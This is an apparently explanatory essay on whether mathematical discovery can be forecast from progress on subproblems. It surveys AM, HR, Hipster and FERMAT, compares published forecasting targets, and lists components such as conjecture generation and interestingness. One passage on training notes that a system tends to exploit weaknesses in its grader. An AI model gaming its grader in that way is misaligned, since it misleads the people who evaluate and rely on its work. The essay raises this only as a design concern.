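# Forecasting when mathematical discovery will be automated from progress on its subproblems

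## What automated theory exploration is, and the argument from solved subproblems

Automated theory exploration is the attempt to build computer systems that develop mathematics without being told what to prove. Such a system forms its own concepts, makes conjectures about them, proves or refutes the conjectures, and selects the results worth keeping. Work on it dates from the 1970s, and most of the programs have stayed in elementary areas such as whole numbers, graphs, finite groups, and lists. The term is narrower than mathematical discovery, which covers any new result, including answers to problems people had already stated.

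Proof is only one part of a mathematician's output. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, describes the usual journal paper as background, definition, theorem and proof. He adds that a new concept with no interesting provable properties, and no obvious use for earlier results, is unlikely to count as a discovery. Somebody has to choose the definition and decide that the theorem is worth stating. Computers have made most of their visible progress on problems that people had already chosen. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, write that we have learned to expect AI to settle problems posed by humans, and ask whether it can also find important new structures on its own.

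Some forecasters think they can predict when mathematical discovery will be automated. They reason that mathematical work breaks into parts, that computers have solved one part after another, and that computers will solve the rest at a pace that can be estimated from past results.

### Checking, finding and exploring

The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6; those of 13 are 1 and 13; those of 49 are 1, 7 and 49. A whole number with exactly two divisors is called a prime. A small theorem about divisors is that a number has exactly three if and only if it is the square of a prime.

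To prove this, suppose n has exactly three divisors. Two of them are 1 and n; call the third d. Then n/d is also a divisor, and it is neither 1 nor n, so it must be d, and n = d². Any divisor of d also divides n and is smaller than n, so it is 1 or d, and d is prime. Conversely, the square of a prime p has only the divisors 1, p and p².

A proof assistant is software, such as Mizar, HOL Light, Isabelle or Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone must first translate the ordinary text into that language. Mathematicians call this formalization, or autoformalization when a machine does the translating. In Lean the theorem reads:

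```
theorem three_divisors (n : ℕ) :
    n.divisors.card = 3 ↔ ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n = p ^ 2
```

The words `divisors` and `Prime` come from Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. Writing mathematics formally requires decisions that prose skips. For instance, every whole number divides 0, so 0 ought to have infinitely many divisors, but Mathlib by convention gives it none. The proof comes below the statement, and Lean rejects it if a step does not follow. Lean does not check whether numbers with three divisors matter.

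Automated theorem proving means finding a proof given only the statement. For the three-divisor theorem, the program must come up with the idea of pairing d with n/d. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that a blind search takes time on the order of b^D, where b is the number of possible moves at each step and D is the number of steps in the proof. Real provers therefore depend on discarding moves. Automated theorem proving dates from the early years of computing. Avigad recalls in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* that in 1954 a program by Martin Davis proved that the sum of two even numbers is even.

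In practice, people mix checking proofs with finding them. In 2004, Avigad and his students used Isabelle to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. The last file of the proof ran to 4,000 lines and called Isabelle's built-in automation about a thousand times. Each call was a small search that saved a person from spelling out a step.

In exploration, the system starts with only the notion of a divisor and has no theorem to aim at. To reach the same result, it would have to count divisors, sort numbers by the count, decide that numbers with two divisors deserve a name, notice that those with three are all squares, connect the two groups, and only then prove something. At each step it could have done something else and still produced only true statements. Barkeshli and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which a system joins k true statements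 in pairs with "and", then repeatedly joins the results in the same way. After j rounds there are roughly k to the power 2^j statements, so in three rounds ten theorems become a hundred million correct statements that aren't worth reading.

Even statements that are both new and provable are easy to generate. The 2020 Quanta Magazine article *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* describes a Google group led by Christian Szegedy that had a neural network generate and prove theorems with no further guidance. About 13 percent of its thousands of conjectures were both provable and absent from the database. Josef Urban's group in Prague took a similar approach and generated more than 50,000 formulas, but Urban conceded that his provers could not yet handle the more interesting ones. An explorer therefore needs a measure of interestingness to judge which concepts and conjectures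 deserve further work.

It also needs concept formation, which means introducing definitions that organize results or make new ones possible. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib, about 600 lines, expands to around 10^104 when written out in Lean's most basic terms. Nobody could find or read that proof without the definitions that shorten it.

### AM, from sets to primes

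*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a doctoral project at Stanford, made exploration famous. The program started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, or facets, for information such as definitions, examples, generalizations and worth, and most slots began empty. All the program did was choose a slot of some concept and try to fill it.

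About 250 heuristics, if-then rules of thumb, drove the choice. A typical one runs: if very few examples of X turn up, add the task "generalize X" to the list of things to do, with the reason that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. A rule could fill in a slot, create a new concept, or propose a new task. Proposed tasks went onto an agenda, each with its reasons attached and a number from 0 to 1000 for every reason. One formula turned these into a priority:

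$$\text{Worth}(J)=\left\lVert\sqrt{\textstyle\sum R_i^2}\,\right\rVert\times\big[0.2\,W(A)+0.3\,W(F)+0.5\,W(C)\big]$$

Here the R's are the ratings of the reasons, and the W's are the worths of the act (such as checking), the facet and the concept. The double bars mean division by 1000, with a ceiling of 1. Lenat's example is the task of checking the examples of primes, with worths of 100, 700 and 800 and four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root is about 648, which becomes 0.648 after division, and the bracket is 630, so the priority is about 408. The program took the task with the highest priority, gathered the relevant rules, ran them until its allowance of time and memory was used up, and went back to the agenda. Lenat's experiments indicated that the exact form of the formula hardly mattered. The ratings of the reasons guided the program, and Lenat had hand-written the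 functions that computed them.

The concept of number was derived from equality. Randomly chosen lists are almost never equal, so the rule about rare examples put "generalize equality" on the agenda. This produced a looser relation, "has the same length as". An operation called Canonize then replaced every element of a list with the same token, T, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named the resulting bags of T's "Numbers" at task 44. Multiplication followed at task 57, and then an operation that listed a number's divisors.

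The printed run picks up from there at task 65, in which the program computed divisors for 26 numbers. Task 66 came from a general rule that extreme cases are worth examining, so the program looked for numbers with very few divisors. None had zero, and only the number 1 had exactly one. The program found 24 numbers with two divisors, saw no obvious pattern, and created a concept for them. It also found 11 numbers with three divisors. To look for a pattern, it picked one of these, 49, listed the other known concepts that applied to it (odd numbers, perfect squares), and tested each on the remaining ten. Only "perfect square" fit them all. In task 67, the program took the square roots of these 11 numbers and found that each root had exactly two divisors. The converse also held on the examples. The program estimated the chance of coincidence at under one in a thousand and raised the interestingness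 scores of both concepts, from 100 to 600 for numbers with two divisors and from 200 to 700 for numbers with three. The user then typed an instruction to call the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

This is the theorem from the previous pages, without its proof. AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It reached both conjectures by applying similar rules to multiplication and addition.

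Lenat reports that AM's performance then got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. It never mastered remainders, "greater than" or greatest common divisors, and it found nothing interesting about exponentiation, which stopped its progress in number theory. He explained this by calling heuristics "compiled hindsight". The rules he had supplied summed up experience with sets and simple operations, and AM had trouble forming new rules for the new concepts. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* later gave much the same account, and Lenat's *EURISKO* described a successor program meant to learn its own heuristics.

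### How much of AM was Lenat?

Besides the stall, critics complained that nobody could tell what had produced the program's success. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, treated it as an example of AI research with impressive performance but obscure techniques. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called it a successful demonstration but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped. Lenat had been open about some of this. He had edited the wording of the printed run and cut tangential tasks from it. Where the printed run refers to numbers "with 2 divisors", the program had only a class of numbers that the divisor operation maps to two-element sets.

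In his defence, he also wrote that it would have been unfair to include guidance that could help in only one situation, and the rule about extreme cases did work repeatedly. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, the program was almost as productive in that field.

Haase, who rebuilt parts of the program at MIT, identifies a step that fell short of that standard in *Discovery Systems* (1987). Canonize worked only once, to get from bags to numbers. It recognized only a few fixed ways that lists can resemble one another, and its outputs had no internal structure for it to work on again. It produced a token standing for a class of lists, and on Haase's reading, the token became connected to the idea of number when Lenat typed the name. All of AM's numerical results depend on the step from bags to numbers. Haase's account of the primes also differs from Lenat's printed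 run, because he says the concept arose from factorizations that happen to be pairs. The two may describe different runs, but a reader can't tell, and Ritchie and Hanna had a similar complaint.

The path from divisors to primes looks like a fair piece of exploration by general rules. The path from sets to numbers looks prepared. And Colton leaves AM out of his survey altogether, because he restricts it to programs that have actually added to mathematics. (Lenat claimed a couple of bits of new mathematics that AM had inspired, chiefly about numbers with unusually many divisors.)

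### HR, QuickSpec and Hipster

Colton's own program, HR, dates from the late 1990s and replaced AM's many heuristics with a small set of production rules, which are general methods for turning old concepts into new ones. Given the concept "d divides n", one rule counts the divisors, which yields the number of divisors of n. Another fixes that number at a particular value, and with the value 2 it yields the primes. A third combines concepts, and can yield the numbers that are divisible by their own number of divisors: 1, 2, 8, 9, 12 and so on (12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12). Colton called these refactorable numbers, and the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which rejects uninteresting sequences, accepted them.

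HR makes conjectures by comparing lists of examples. If two concepts have the same known examples, it conjectures that they are equivalent. If every known example of one concept is also an example of another, it conjectures that the first implies the second. If a concept has no known examples, it conjectures that none exist. It then passes the conjecture to a separate theorem prover and to software that searches for counterexamples. Colton himself proved that no perfect number is refactorable (a perfect number, like 6 or 28, is half the sum of its divisors), after reaching the conjecture with theory-formation techniques and checking it by computer algebra for perfect numbers up to 10^54. HR's measures of interestingness were hand-coded, as AM's had been, but some recent systems learn theirs.

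A later family of programs did not invent concepts but did the rest more thoroughly. One early member, IsaCoSy, systematically built well-formed conjectures and tried to prove them in Isabelle, as Barkeshli and colleagues recount. QuickSpec, which came out of work on testing software, starts with functions that the user supplies, such as `reverse`, which turns a list around, and `++`, which joins two lists. It enumerates every expression up to a chosen size that can be built from them, including `xs`, `reverse xs`, `xs ++ ys`, `reverse (xs ++ ys)` and `reverse ys ++ reverse xs`. It then evaluates the expressions on random lists and groups those whose values agree in every test. Any two expressions in the same group form a candidate equation. In this example, `reverse (xs ++ ys)` and `reverse ys ++ reverse xs` end up in the same group, which gives the law that reversing a joined list is the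 same as reversing each piece and joining them in the opposite order.

Most of the candidates are redundant. For example, if reversing twice changes nothing, then reversing three times equals reversing once, so QuickSpec keeps the first law and drops the second. The remaining equations have passed testing but have not been proved. Hipster tries to prove them inside Isabelle. It first tries routine automation on each equation and discards any it can prove that way as too easy. It then tries harder methods on the rest, mainly mathematical induction, and can use the theorems it proves in later proofs. By this fairly modest standard, a theorem is "interesting" if it is true and the routine tactics cannot prove it.

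### The argument in numbered form

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem within ten years. This was the first well-known forecast of automated mathematical discovery to give a date. A forecaster today would put it roughly as follows.

1. Automated theory exploration consists of parts A to N.
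2. Computers have already solved several of these, say A to F.
3. The others, G to N, are falling at a rate that one can measure.
4. So a system that explores mathematics by itself will arrive within Y years.

The forecaster's subproblems are pieces of mathematical work, such as proof search or conjecture generation, that one can define and measure separately. Examples appear in a loop that Barkeshli and colleagues see in all the recent systems they discuss. The system picks a goal, attempts it, learns from the attempt (by improving its prover or turning a recurring pattern into a definition), and selects what to add to or remove from its stored knowledge.

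Premise 1 requires a complete list of subproblems, and the history of AM suggests that completeness is hard to ensure in advance. AM had rules for forming concepts, spotting patterns and ranking what it found, but it had no way to make new heuristics. Lenat reports that when he designed AM, he did not foresee the need to let it inspect and write its own rules. A list of subproblems can lack an item that people discover only when they run the whole system.

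The premise also requires the parts to work together. Haase argues that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use the concepts it produces as input to the next round, which he calls closing the cycle. Canonize did its own job but failed that requirement. Closure is a property of the connections between parts, so a forecaster's checklist of individual parts will omit it unless joining them is listed as a separate subproblem.

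An incomplete list of subproblems makes a forecast too early. A forecast can also be too late, because the list may include subproblems that people need to solve but a machine doesn't. Barkeshli and colleagues wonder whether one could do mathematics without conjectures, given a powerful enough prover. If so, a forecaster who waits for progress on conjecture generation could be waiting for something machines don't need.

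Premise 2 depends on what "solved" means. In 1977, a forecaster could have concluded from AM that concept formation, conjecture generation and interestingness were solved, at least in outline, and that proof was the main part left. Haase recalls that AM seemed at the time to bring "super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". Each of those conclusions would have rested on a real result, but AM obtained its results in elementary set theory and arithmetic, using rules written by someone who already knew about primes. For the argument to hold, a solved part has to work under the conditions in which an explorer would use it, on concepts that the system has only just made up and with no person choosing the domain. Hipster generates good conjectures in the form of equations between functions that a user has supplied, but this is little evidence that conjecture generation is solved for any other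 kind.

Premise 3 asks for a yardstick that stays the same over the years, and asks for one on every part that remains. Averages will not do, because the slowest part sets the date. If the parts G to N fall at times T_G to T_N, and joining them takes a further time J, the whole arrives at

$$T=\max(T_G,\dots,T_N)+J,$$

and fast progress on seven of the eight leaves T where it was if the eighth is the last to fall. This is where I think — or rather, where the evidence suggests — the argument is weakest.

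Proving has a natural measure of success, since a proof assistant accepts or rejects each proof. There is no agreed measure for the parts of exploring that distinguish it from proving. Barkeshli and colleagues say that it is not known what objective a discovering system should optimize, and that how to reward it for creating abstractions is still an open research problem. A rate measured on proofs can therefore be sound and still carry no information about T for concept formation.

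Finally, the conclusion depends on the measured rates continuing and on the solved subproblems adding up to the event being forecast. If that event is a program that forms concepts and finds patterns in them, it had already happened by 1976 with Lenat's AM. Lenat wrote that AM had no stopping point and would go on forever, but a footnote limited this to about 100,000 memory cells and a couple of hours of computing. Barkeshli and colleagues propose as their acid test that a system keep making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. As of April 2026, after fifty years of work on the subproblems, they knew of no system that had passed.

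## Defining the target and listing the subproblems

A forecast needs an event that either has or hasn't happened by its date. People have proposed very different events for automated mathematics. Some require only one famous proof, others require a machine that can answer almost any question a mathematician asks, and very few require the machine to come up with the questions.

### Five published targets

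The narrowest target comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024). An AI system "operating independently" has to settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal has to publish the proof or disproof. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025, July 2036 six months later, and December 2035 by June 2026. Only 14 to 17 people had answered, so one or two newcomers could have caused much of this movement. The June 2026 forecast gave a 26.5 percent chance of a date before 2030 and a 7.3 percent chance of one after January 2070.

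An older question on the site, opened by the user isinlor (2020), is whether the next solution to a Millennium problem will come from AI. The forecast was 38 percent in November 2025. Because the question compares AI with people, a "no" could mean only that a person solved one first.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim that tests the phrase "operating independently". It said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to TechSpot, as many as 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a formal proof in Lean, which outside mathematicians had yet to review. The mathematician Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, as Scientific American reported.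 Buckmaster attributes much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The headline of the Metaculus question doesn't settle whether a system that uses a living mathematician's method has operated independently, even if the proof is correct and everyone agrees on the facts. A similar market question, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, is more explicit. People may design and train the model, but they may not add logical steps or insights to the proof. This rules out hints during the run but doesn't specify what the system may have read beforehand. The two questions also date the event differently. Metaculus uses the journal publication date, while the market uses the date the paper first becomes public. Peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, so the two dates for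 the same proof could be more than a year apart.

Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* forecasts a general ability, which he calls "vastly superhuman math AI". He means a system that takes a problem and returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, wrote the post after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. He thinks such a system is a serious possibility within four to eight years (roughly 2029 to 2033). This range doesn't account for AI speeding up AI research, or for a catastrophe or coordinated slowdown, any of which could change it.

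This target would be hard to judge because nobody knows how long a person would have needed for a problem that no person has solved. A judge would have to either use problems with known but unpublished solutions or wait until people solve the problems too.

The Birch test, named after one of the two mathematicians behind the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, requires an AI-guided discovery to be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial, as Yang-Hui He (2025) explains in *Mathematics*. "Automatic" means that no human chooses the data, the literature or the algorithm. "Interpretable" means that an expert can attach a meaning to the result, and "non-trivial" means that it matters to the scientific community. A good conjecture could pass without a proof. As of November 2025, Yang-Hui He thought that only three results had arguably come close: a formula for the Jones polynomial (a quantity attached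 to knots), the murmuration conjectures in number theory, and some unstable singularities of the Euler equations for fluids. The test doesn't specify who decides whether a result matters, or how much it must matter.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) grades individual results by who did the mathematics and how significant the result is. The scheme is modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars and accompanies Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. The letter H means the work was primarily human, C means it was a collaboration, and A means it was essentially autonomous. A number from 0 to 4 gives the significance. Level 0 is fit for a contest or a student exercise, level 1 is new but falls short of a paper, and level 2 is publishable. Level 3 is a major advance of the kind published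 in the top five general journals, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues rated their best autonomous result A2 and knew of none close to level 3.

The letter depends on conventions that a forecaster should know. A result gets an H if a conversation with AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution, even if the research would not have happened otherwise. A result can get an A even when people posed the question, so a system could reach A4 without posing any questions itself. Level 2 is deliberately wide enough to cover the vast majority of professional papers, so a lot of progress could take place within it without changing the grade.

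Only Barkeshli and colleagues describe a system that explores, and they list ten criteria for it. The agent works in a language open-ended enough to express new theorems and concepts, and its proofs can be verified. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning that it doesn't follow easily from what the agent already knows. It proposes theorems and proves them, proposes definitions, selects a few of its proposals as discoveries, and explains why it selected them. It can produce a research program as well as a proof. Independent evidence supports its choices, and it keeps making discoveries when it runs in a closed loop.

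The agent has to go beyond its own starting point but not beyond human knowledge, so a program that rebuilt known number theory from the axioms could qualify. But the criteria set no thresholds for "a small number" or "particularly interesting". Barkeshli and colleagues had three AI models grade five existing systems against the list, and the models often disagreed about the same system. A forecaster betting on these criteria would first have to specify the starting library, the length of the run and the judges.

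### One counterexample and five verdicts

Suppose a mathematician suspects that an inequality holds for every graph (a set of dots, some joined by lines) and types it into an AI system. Thirty hours later, without further help, the system returns a graph with 43 dots that violates the inequality, and a Lean proof that it does. She writes up the result, and a respectable journal publishes it.

| Target | Verdict | Reason |
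|---|---|---|
| Millennium problem (Metaculus) | No | The inequality isn't a Millennium problem |
| Vastly superhuman math AI (Hilton) | Undecided | One success doesn't establish a general ability, and thirty hours is too slow |
| Birch test (He) | Probably no | A person supplied the conjecture; its importance is open to argument |
| Autonomy and significance (Feng and colleagues) | A2 | The mathematics came from the machine, and a journal accepted it |
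| Ten criteria (Barkeshli and colleagues) | No | The system proposed no theorem, formed no concept and selected nothing |

Changing the story moves the verdicts in different directions. If she had asked about the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem on where a certain function equals zero, a counterexample would probably satisfy Metaculus and rise to A4. The system would still fail most of the ten criteria. (Barkeshli and colleagues do count the solution of an open problem as a mathematical discovery, but they do so in a separate passage on tests.)

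If the system had thought of the inequality itself and then refuted it, it would do better on the ten criteria and be more automatic in the Birch sense. But its grade would probably drop to A0. Much of a counterexample's value comes from people having believed the conjecture, so journals have little use for a counterexample to a guess that nobody held.

A date estimated for one of these targets can't be used directly for another. For example, estimating when a machine will meet Hilton's definition is different from estimating when automated theory exploration will arrive, because in Hilton's definition a person supplies the problem. The ten criteria match exploration most closely, though they are vague.

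### Seven subproblems

The target also determines which pieces of work belong on the forecaster's list. For exploration, a reasonable list has seven.

| Subproblem | What goes in | What comes out | How to check it | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | A statement and a library of known results | A proof or disproof | A proof assistant, or experts if the proof is in prose | Long and usable |
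| Formalization | Ordinary mathematical text | The same text in a formal language | A proof assistant checks the proof; a reader must check that the statement kept its meaning | Usable |
| Search for constructions and counterexamples | A property, often with a numerical score | An object | Compute the property or the score | Usable, on problems that suit it |
| Conjecture generation | Examples, or a body of theorems | Statements that may be true | Try to prove or refute them; their worth needs a separate judgement | Decades of results but no common yardstick |
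| Concept formation | A theory | A new definition | See what later work does with it | Thin, and mostly rediscovery |
| Judging interestingness | A concept or statement, and the theory around it | A score or ranking | Compare it with what mathematicians select | Barely begun |
| Explanation | A proof or an object | An account that a person can follow and reuse | Ask readers | Almost none |

Proof search, formalization and construction have the best records because a computer can do most of the checking. Those records still depend on who picked the problems. One large trial covered 67 mathematical problems and used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs and scores what they construct. The problems involved finding bounds or numerical counterexamples, a type that particularly suits this sort of search. Success in the trial is therefore good evidence about questions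 whose answers can be scored, but weak evidence about the many other questions in mathematics.

Explanation may not belong on the list of subproblems for every target. The Birch test requires it, since a result must mean something to an expert, but a formal proof is enough under Hilton's definition. Barkeshli and colleagues ask an agent to give reasons, though not necessarily in natural language. They also note that a good explanation depends on the reader, and that a superhuman AI mathematician might find two pages on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adequate. Progress on explanation is therefore hard to measure without first choosing an audience, and a forecaster could reasonably leave it out if the target is a machine whose results only have to satisfy itself or another machine.

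### Two missing ingredients

Hilton's own list is much shorter. He first observes that a computer can easily check mathematics, and that in other fields where automatic feedback is easy to get, such as board games, researchers built superhuman AI with relatively little effort. He adds that AI went from struggling with grade-school problems to an IMO gold medal in about four years. But to pass human level, a system needs feedback on problems that people can't solve, which a fixed collection of human solutions can't provide. Hilton thinks two ingredients would provide it, given sufficient scale.

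One subproblem is generating problems automatically. The problems must be varied enough to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty must rise in small enough steps for the system to learn from them. He thinks current language models, with careful prompting or extra training, may already be good enough.

The other is reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics. A system in training tends to exploit any weakness in its grader, so the grader has to be robust. Hilton doubts that a purely informal grader could remain reliable as the system improves, or that a purely formal setting could capture which problems mathematicians find interesting. He regards translation as basically a coding problem, more laborious than deep, and events since then support him on that last point. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that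 Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, largely on its own, in eleven days. However, the proof was already known, and nobody disputes what the theorem means. In training, the system would have to translate a stream of new problems correctly with nobody reading them.

One commenter thought the second ingredient might be unnecessary. The commenter suspected that the 2025 IMO results came from better checking of informal proofs, without formalization, and pointed out that human mathematicians have got better at proving things mostly by checking each other's prose. Hilton agreed about the IMO results but replied that training probably still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which run out beyond human level, and that machine learning is less robust than people.

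Later evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Aletheia relies on an informal checker and gives no answer when the checker doesn't accept its solution. Feng and colleagues report that 98.3 percent of the answers it returned on olympiad-style problems were correct. On PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 percent of the problems, and just over 82 percent of those answers were correct. Informal checking works, but it gets less reliable as the mathematics gets more advanced, as Hilton worried it would.

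Another commenter questioned the target, having got the impression from some mathematicians that the big bottleneck is deciding what to prove, and that this is much harder to verify formally. The objection leaves Hilton's date range largely unchanged, because his definition doesn't require the machine to choose what to prove. But it matters to anyone who reads the range as a forecast of exploration, because Hilton's problem generator has to produce useful practice problems, which may not be worth anyone's attention afterwards.

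### Generating conjectures

The simplest way to produce conjectures is to apply rules that don't preserve truth. For example, a program that has proved that A implies B can propose that B implies A. Barkeshli and colleagues observe that, in the right context, such conjectures are far more likely to be true than random statements. A more systematic method is to generalize from examples, as the program HR did.

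Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, works this way on graphs. It conjectures inequalities between numerical properties, and mathematicians have written many papers about its suggestions. A 2026 version also adds graphs chosen to try to disprove its own conjectures. But users decide which objects and numerical properties it considers. The number of published papers also isn't enough to calculate a success rate, because it doesn't include the conjectures people discarded.

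Minimo, a more recent system, starts from a few axioms and trains a language model only on its own output. It measures how hard each conjecture was for its prover and trains the generator to produce conjectures that are just barely solvable. If a proof attempt fails, the system still learns from the intermediate results it did prove. This is a small version of Hilton's graded supply of problems. It also illustrates the commenter's point, because whether a conjecture is barely solvable depends on the prover's current ability, not on the conjecture's value. Minimo never adds to its initial definitions.

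More systems appeared in 2026. According to Gangloff, Moonshine, an autonomous research agent centred on conjecture generation, leaves the choice of output to critic agents. Another system favours theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements. Each group judges its output by its own rule, so the results don't form a single series to extrapolate from.

### Forming concepts

One way to find a useful definition is to look for repetition. Two systems that learn to write programs, DreamCoder and Stitch, search what they already have for recurring patterns and give the best ones a name. Stitch scores a candidate definition A by how much shorter it makes the corpus P:

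$$U(A)=\text{cost}(P)-\text{cost}(A)-\text{cost}(P\text{ rewritten with }A)$$

Suppose a five-symbol phrase occurs 40 times in the corpus. Replacing every occurrence with a single symbol saves 160 symbols, and the definition adds five, so U is 155. If the phrase occurs only once, the replacement saves four symbols and U is −1.

Barkeshli and colleagues speculate that finding an abstraction of size c in a corpus of size N takes time on the order of N times b^c, where b is the number of plausible choices at each step. If b is 2, each extra symbol in the definition would double the search time.

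The formula also values a concept only by its past use. When AM created the concept of numbers with two divisors, no other concept used it yet, so a compression score would have rejected the primes. An explorer needs some way to estimate a concept's value before other concepts use it.

### Learning a measure of interestingness

Early programs used measures of interestingness that their designers wrote by hand. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) compared five such programs and identified the notions of interestingness the programs shared. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) try to have a machine learn the measure. Their paper is the most complete recent experiment on exploration. It combines FERMAT, an environment in which a program can build a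 theory, with EvoAbstract, a method for finding a measure to steer the program.

FERMAT stores a theory as a graph. The nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the program used the first to make the second. Each node holds a symbolic definition, Python code that tests whether the definition applies to a given input, and lists of known examples and non-examples. The code may return "unknown", for instance when a definition refers to infinitely many numbers.

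At each step the program takes one action. Nine rules make definitions, four make conjectures, and two further actions try to prove or disprove a conjecture with Z3, an existing automated prover. Most of the rules come from HR or resemble its rules. For example, the rule Exists can turn "x times z is y" into "x times some number is y", which means "x divides y". Other rules can then count divisors and define the primes much as HR did. Three of the conjecture rules propose the same kinds of statement as HR (implication, equivalence, and a definition having no examples). The fourth proposes that a definition's only examples are those in a short list.

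The difficulty is that far too many actions are available. An interestingness measure in this setting is a Python function I(m, S) that gives a number to an item m in the context of the theory S, and a fixed procedure uses these numbers to choose actions. To compare measures, Tsoukalas and colleagues drew up a list E of things that a good explorer ought to find. For number theory it has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory problem book, ranging from basic properties of equality and divisibility to Goldbach's conjecture. For the finite field with 27 elements, a small self-contained number system, it has 67. The program earns one point whenever it produces an item on the list, and the best measure is the one that earns the most on average:

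$$I^*=\arg\max_I\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_E(S_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here R_E is the point for taking action a_t in theory S_t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later points worth less.

EvoAbstract searches for such a function by evolution. It keeps four populations of candidate programs. In each of 64 rounds, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes new versions based on some of the high-scoring programs, and the method tests each new version in 16 runs of FERMAT. Every eighth round, the model also extracts useful subroutines from the good programs and stores them in a library for later versions. Without the library, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind technique.

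The final test was 64 runs of 60 seconds each. The figures are the average number of listed items per run. For the two evolutionary methods, they are also averaged over four repetitions of the whole search.

| What guided the search | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic | In the field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best hand-written HR measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
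| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o, without evolution | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best hand-written measure prefers concepts that took few steps to build. Evolved measures beat it clearly in two of the three settings and narrowly in the third. There is less evidence that EvoAbstract's library of subroutines helps. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch only in basic arithmetic, by 1.6 items, and the standard deviation of its results there was 10.5. Tsoukalas and colleagues suspect that the stored subroutines help at first but later limit the language model to familiar patterns.

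Starting from zero, successor and equality, the program found addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors. Starting from arithmetic, it also found powers and primes. The scores are low in absolute terms, since even 24 items is about 13 percent of the number-theory list. However, a small language model and one-minute runs use little compute by the standards of late 2026.

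The failures are more informative. The program made many conjectures, but few of those on the list. In the finite field, it found the operation of adding three copies of an element, but never the conjecture that the field has characteristic 3, meaning that this operation always gives zero. Some of the best measures overrated equality and filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. By the time the program found the primes, the graph had grown so large that the program had trouble choosing anything useful to do with them. AM's progress had also weakened as it moved away from its starting concepts. FERMAT's production rules are still fixed, and Tsoukalas and colleagues say that generating new ones automatically is an open problem.

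This experiment trains and scores its measure of interestingness on the same list of 180 concepts, so the method learns what helps a program rediscover a particular textbook. A new concept that number theorists would find exciting gets no credit if it isn't on the list.

### What mathematicians single out

In a November 2026 preprint, Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava tests interestingness against people's choices, using three traces that mathematicians leave in Lean's library, Mathlib. Contributors mark 3,205 theorems as the main results of a file. Curators put some theorems on lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems. And 1,684 theorems have names, like the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

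Gangloff then tries to predict these choices from features available once a theorem is proved, including the length of its statement, the size of its proof, the depth of the chain of results it relies on, and the variety of subfields it draws on. The score is the probability that a chosen theorem ranks above an unchosen one from the same subfield, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A weighted combination of features scored 0.78 for main results and 0.83 for both listed and named theorems. The ratio of proof size to statement length, which some conjecturing systems use on its own, scored between 0.67 and 0.69. Including how often later theorems used a result did not improve the score.

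The three groups largely agree with one another. A single set of weights kept 91 to 99 percent of the predictive signal for each, and subfields such as algebra and probability turned out to have no detectable tastes of their own. A language model that saw only the statement did somewhat worse than the features, and the two together did better than either. (The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, so its scores are poor evidence about what current systems can do.)

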